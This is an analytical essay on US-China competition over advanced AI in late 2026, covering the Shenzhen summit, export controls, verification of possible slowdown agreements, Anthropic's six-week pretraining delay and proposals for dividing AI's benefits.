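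Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

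Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Fear of falling behind and fear of disaster

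Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival could get ahead, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. One country gains if the other falls behind, but both would suffer from a war or uncontrolled AI. Trump and Xi made some progress on these last two dangers.

The objections to going further were mostly about who would be ahead.

| Who | Position | Main concern |
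|---|---|---|
| Trump | Whoever wins AI wins, and there is probably no second place | Control |
| Chinese officials and state media | A slowdown would preserve American dominance | Shares and control |
| Amodei | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Control |
| Amodei | AI is improving faster than people can make it safe | Safety |
| Altman and Brockman | There should be limits on how far AI exceeds humans | Safety |
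| Xi | AI must stay under human control | Safety, and possibly control |

Trump's position leaves little to negotiate. If the second country gets nothing, losing is about as bad as it can be short of disaster, and that is when racers take the fewest precautions. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi, in Washington, described the competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers. That is closer to Drexler's view that both sides could gain enormously, but a country that is behind would be expected to say it.

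Trump also seems confident of winning. He told reporters that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Fearon pointed out that negotiators have a reason to exaggerate, so Trump may have meant his figure partly to influence Xi. If he believes the figure, he has less reason to share. On Forethought's assumptions, a country should prefer an equal split unless its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent, and a one-year lead hardly justifies that much confidence.

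Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have time to be careful. He would maintain restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and do more to prevent the theft of American models. From China's side, this looks like a request to slow down and accept staying behind. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

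A simple way to separate the two motives is to ask whether someone would support a pause that every country joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to answer this question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Only one of Amodei's reasons, that authoritarian states might build AI first, would disappear if China paused too. His other reasons are the great benefits he expects from AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

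Chinese leaders have safety concerns of their own. Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI. But the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes an article in which the head of China's spy agency also warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. Keeping AI "under human control" may therefore mean different things to the two governments, and in China it could include keeping AI under the Communist Party's control.

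In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit could make losing a race less frightening, because the winner would have less power over the loser. But it would protect the loser only if the winner kept obeying it when no one else could enforce it.

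### Offers to the country that is behind

The United States and China made trade deals that did not depend on restraint in AI. They agreed on better tariff treatment for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China said it would buy American coal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says agricultural trade is a relatively easy subject and could help build trust for harder ones.

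Trump came closest to offering AI itself when he suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He asked for no restraint in exchange. Meanwhile, the November rule took away some of the access Chinese companies already had.

It is also unclear whether China would accept money. Xi urged China and the United States to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He had earlier called for AI to become a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. In July 2026, China launched an international AI organisation with 29 founding members. Together with the dispute over chips, this suggests that China mainly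 wants advanced technology, freedom to catch up and a say in the rules.

A bargain with China would be hard to reach. Dividends from American companies would do little to speed up a Chinese competitor, but they might not interest the Chinese government much. Chips would interest it, but supplying them is among the things most likely to intensify a race. Giving China a say in the rules would avoid that risk, but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report.

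### What each side thinks it could check

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could not tell whether China was keeping its promises: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right, even a generous division of AI's benefits would not make it safe to slow down.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a lawyer and former anti-money-laundering official, accepts that perfect verification is impossible but argues that it would be enough if cheating could be detected and had serious consequences. The US and Chinese governments would agree in advance to slow or pause certain kinds of development when warning signs appeared, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or a company using unusual amounts of computing power. They would not have to share values or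 agree on a permanent limit on the pace of AI development.

The more a government could win by cheating, the more reliable detection has to be. Suppose a government gains 10 units from a secret violation if nobody notices and loses 30 if someone does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. But if the violation could bring a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000 units, that chance would have to exceed 97 per cent. If an agreed division reduced the extra gain from winning to 100 units, 77 per cent would be enough. Sharing the gains could therefore make imperfect inspections good enough, as long as the winner could not cancel the sharing or escape the penalty.

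Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, but only inside companies that had agreed to admit them. thezvi reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less. Amodei told CBS that a speed limit agreed with China would probably be very difficult to achieve.

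The incident channel requires less trust, but the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that they would focus on cases of serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

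In September, a social media account linked to Chinese state media set a different condition for substantive talks. The United States would first have to show that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. The White House accord does not meet this condition, because companies can ignore it. A federal law could meet it, and Congress would not need China's consent to pass one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that each country could reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does.

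The promise about military AI may be the hardest to check, because a government could change the software that controls its weapons without outsiders noticing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system as a step towards automating nuclear launch decisions, and that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. So the country that falls behind in AI could have the strongest reason to break this promise.

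### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

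Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year to contribute to their successors, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

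American companies would lose some of their lead under the rule unless Chinese companies also waited. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, three 90-day waits would erase a nine-month lead. This helps explain why Amodei combines his call for caution with export controls, and why China objects to the combination.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it will probably postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its rivals are still releasing models. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

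Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October, which it said was to protect the model from theft. Preventing theft improves safety, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

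Anthropic's delay shows that a company will accept some restraint without an agreement on how to divide the gains. Anthropic gave up several weeks, but it kept selling its existing models and can resume whenever it judges itself ready. It has not shown that it would accept a delay long enough for a rival to take its place.

### What the public wants

Polls have found for several years that more Americans are worried than excited about AI, so voters are probably more open to a slowdown than their president is. But that worry doesn't show which division of the benefits people would accept, because they can worry for different reasons. A dividend might satisfy someone who wants slower progress to protect their job, but it would not reassure someone who fears extinction.

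Money will matter more to voters if AI replaces workers. Employees' pay and benefits amount to roughly half of American economic output. That share began to decline long before modern AI, but widespread automation could make it fall much faster.

Senator Sanders expects his proposed public fund to pay every American roughly $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 each would cost about $340 billion, or about 1 per cent of output, so it would make up for a fall of only about one percentage point in workers' share of output. If AI replaced most workers, voters would probably demand far more.

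These voters can punish leaders for a deal they dislike, and a deal with China could be unpopular even among people who want AI to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that rushing safety rules into law would mean losing the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". A president who gave China chips or equity in exchange for restraint would have to answer the charge of losing that race.

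### Whether a division has to come first

In the autumn, rivals accepted some restraint without first agreeing how to divide the gains from advanced AI. The governments agreed on an incident channel, competing companies signed common safety commitments, and Anthropic delayed a model. But none of these steps was likely to change who wins the race. Rivals may still need some agreement about the outcome before they accept restraint large enough to affect it.

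Two other explanations fit the evidence equally well. Trump may have refused to slow down because he thinks the danger is small, in which case he would see little reason to offer China a share. Or the main obstacle may be verification, as Sacks claims. Governments would need better evidence of the danger in the first case, or better inspections in the second, before dividing the benefits could help. Small agreements could provide some of both. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that talks could help each government understand the risks and build confidence, though he thought the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

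Even a rule that is only about safety would affect which country has the advantage. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, and both countries agree not to build models above a certain level until safety researchers have had a year to study models at that level. If American companies reach the level first and wait out the year, Chinese companies will catch up after nine months, so Trump would object. If both countries instead stop where they are today, the United States will keep its lead for as long as the pause lasts, so Xi would object.

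A compromise could let China close part of the gap before both countries stop. The two governments would then bargain over months of progress, much as the two powers in the ten-unit example bargained over units, and the American government would want something in return for each month it gave up. It might ask for inspections of Chinese data centres, which would also help with verification. Neither government has publicly offered such a trade.
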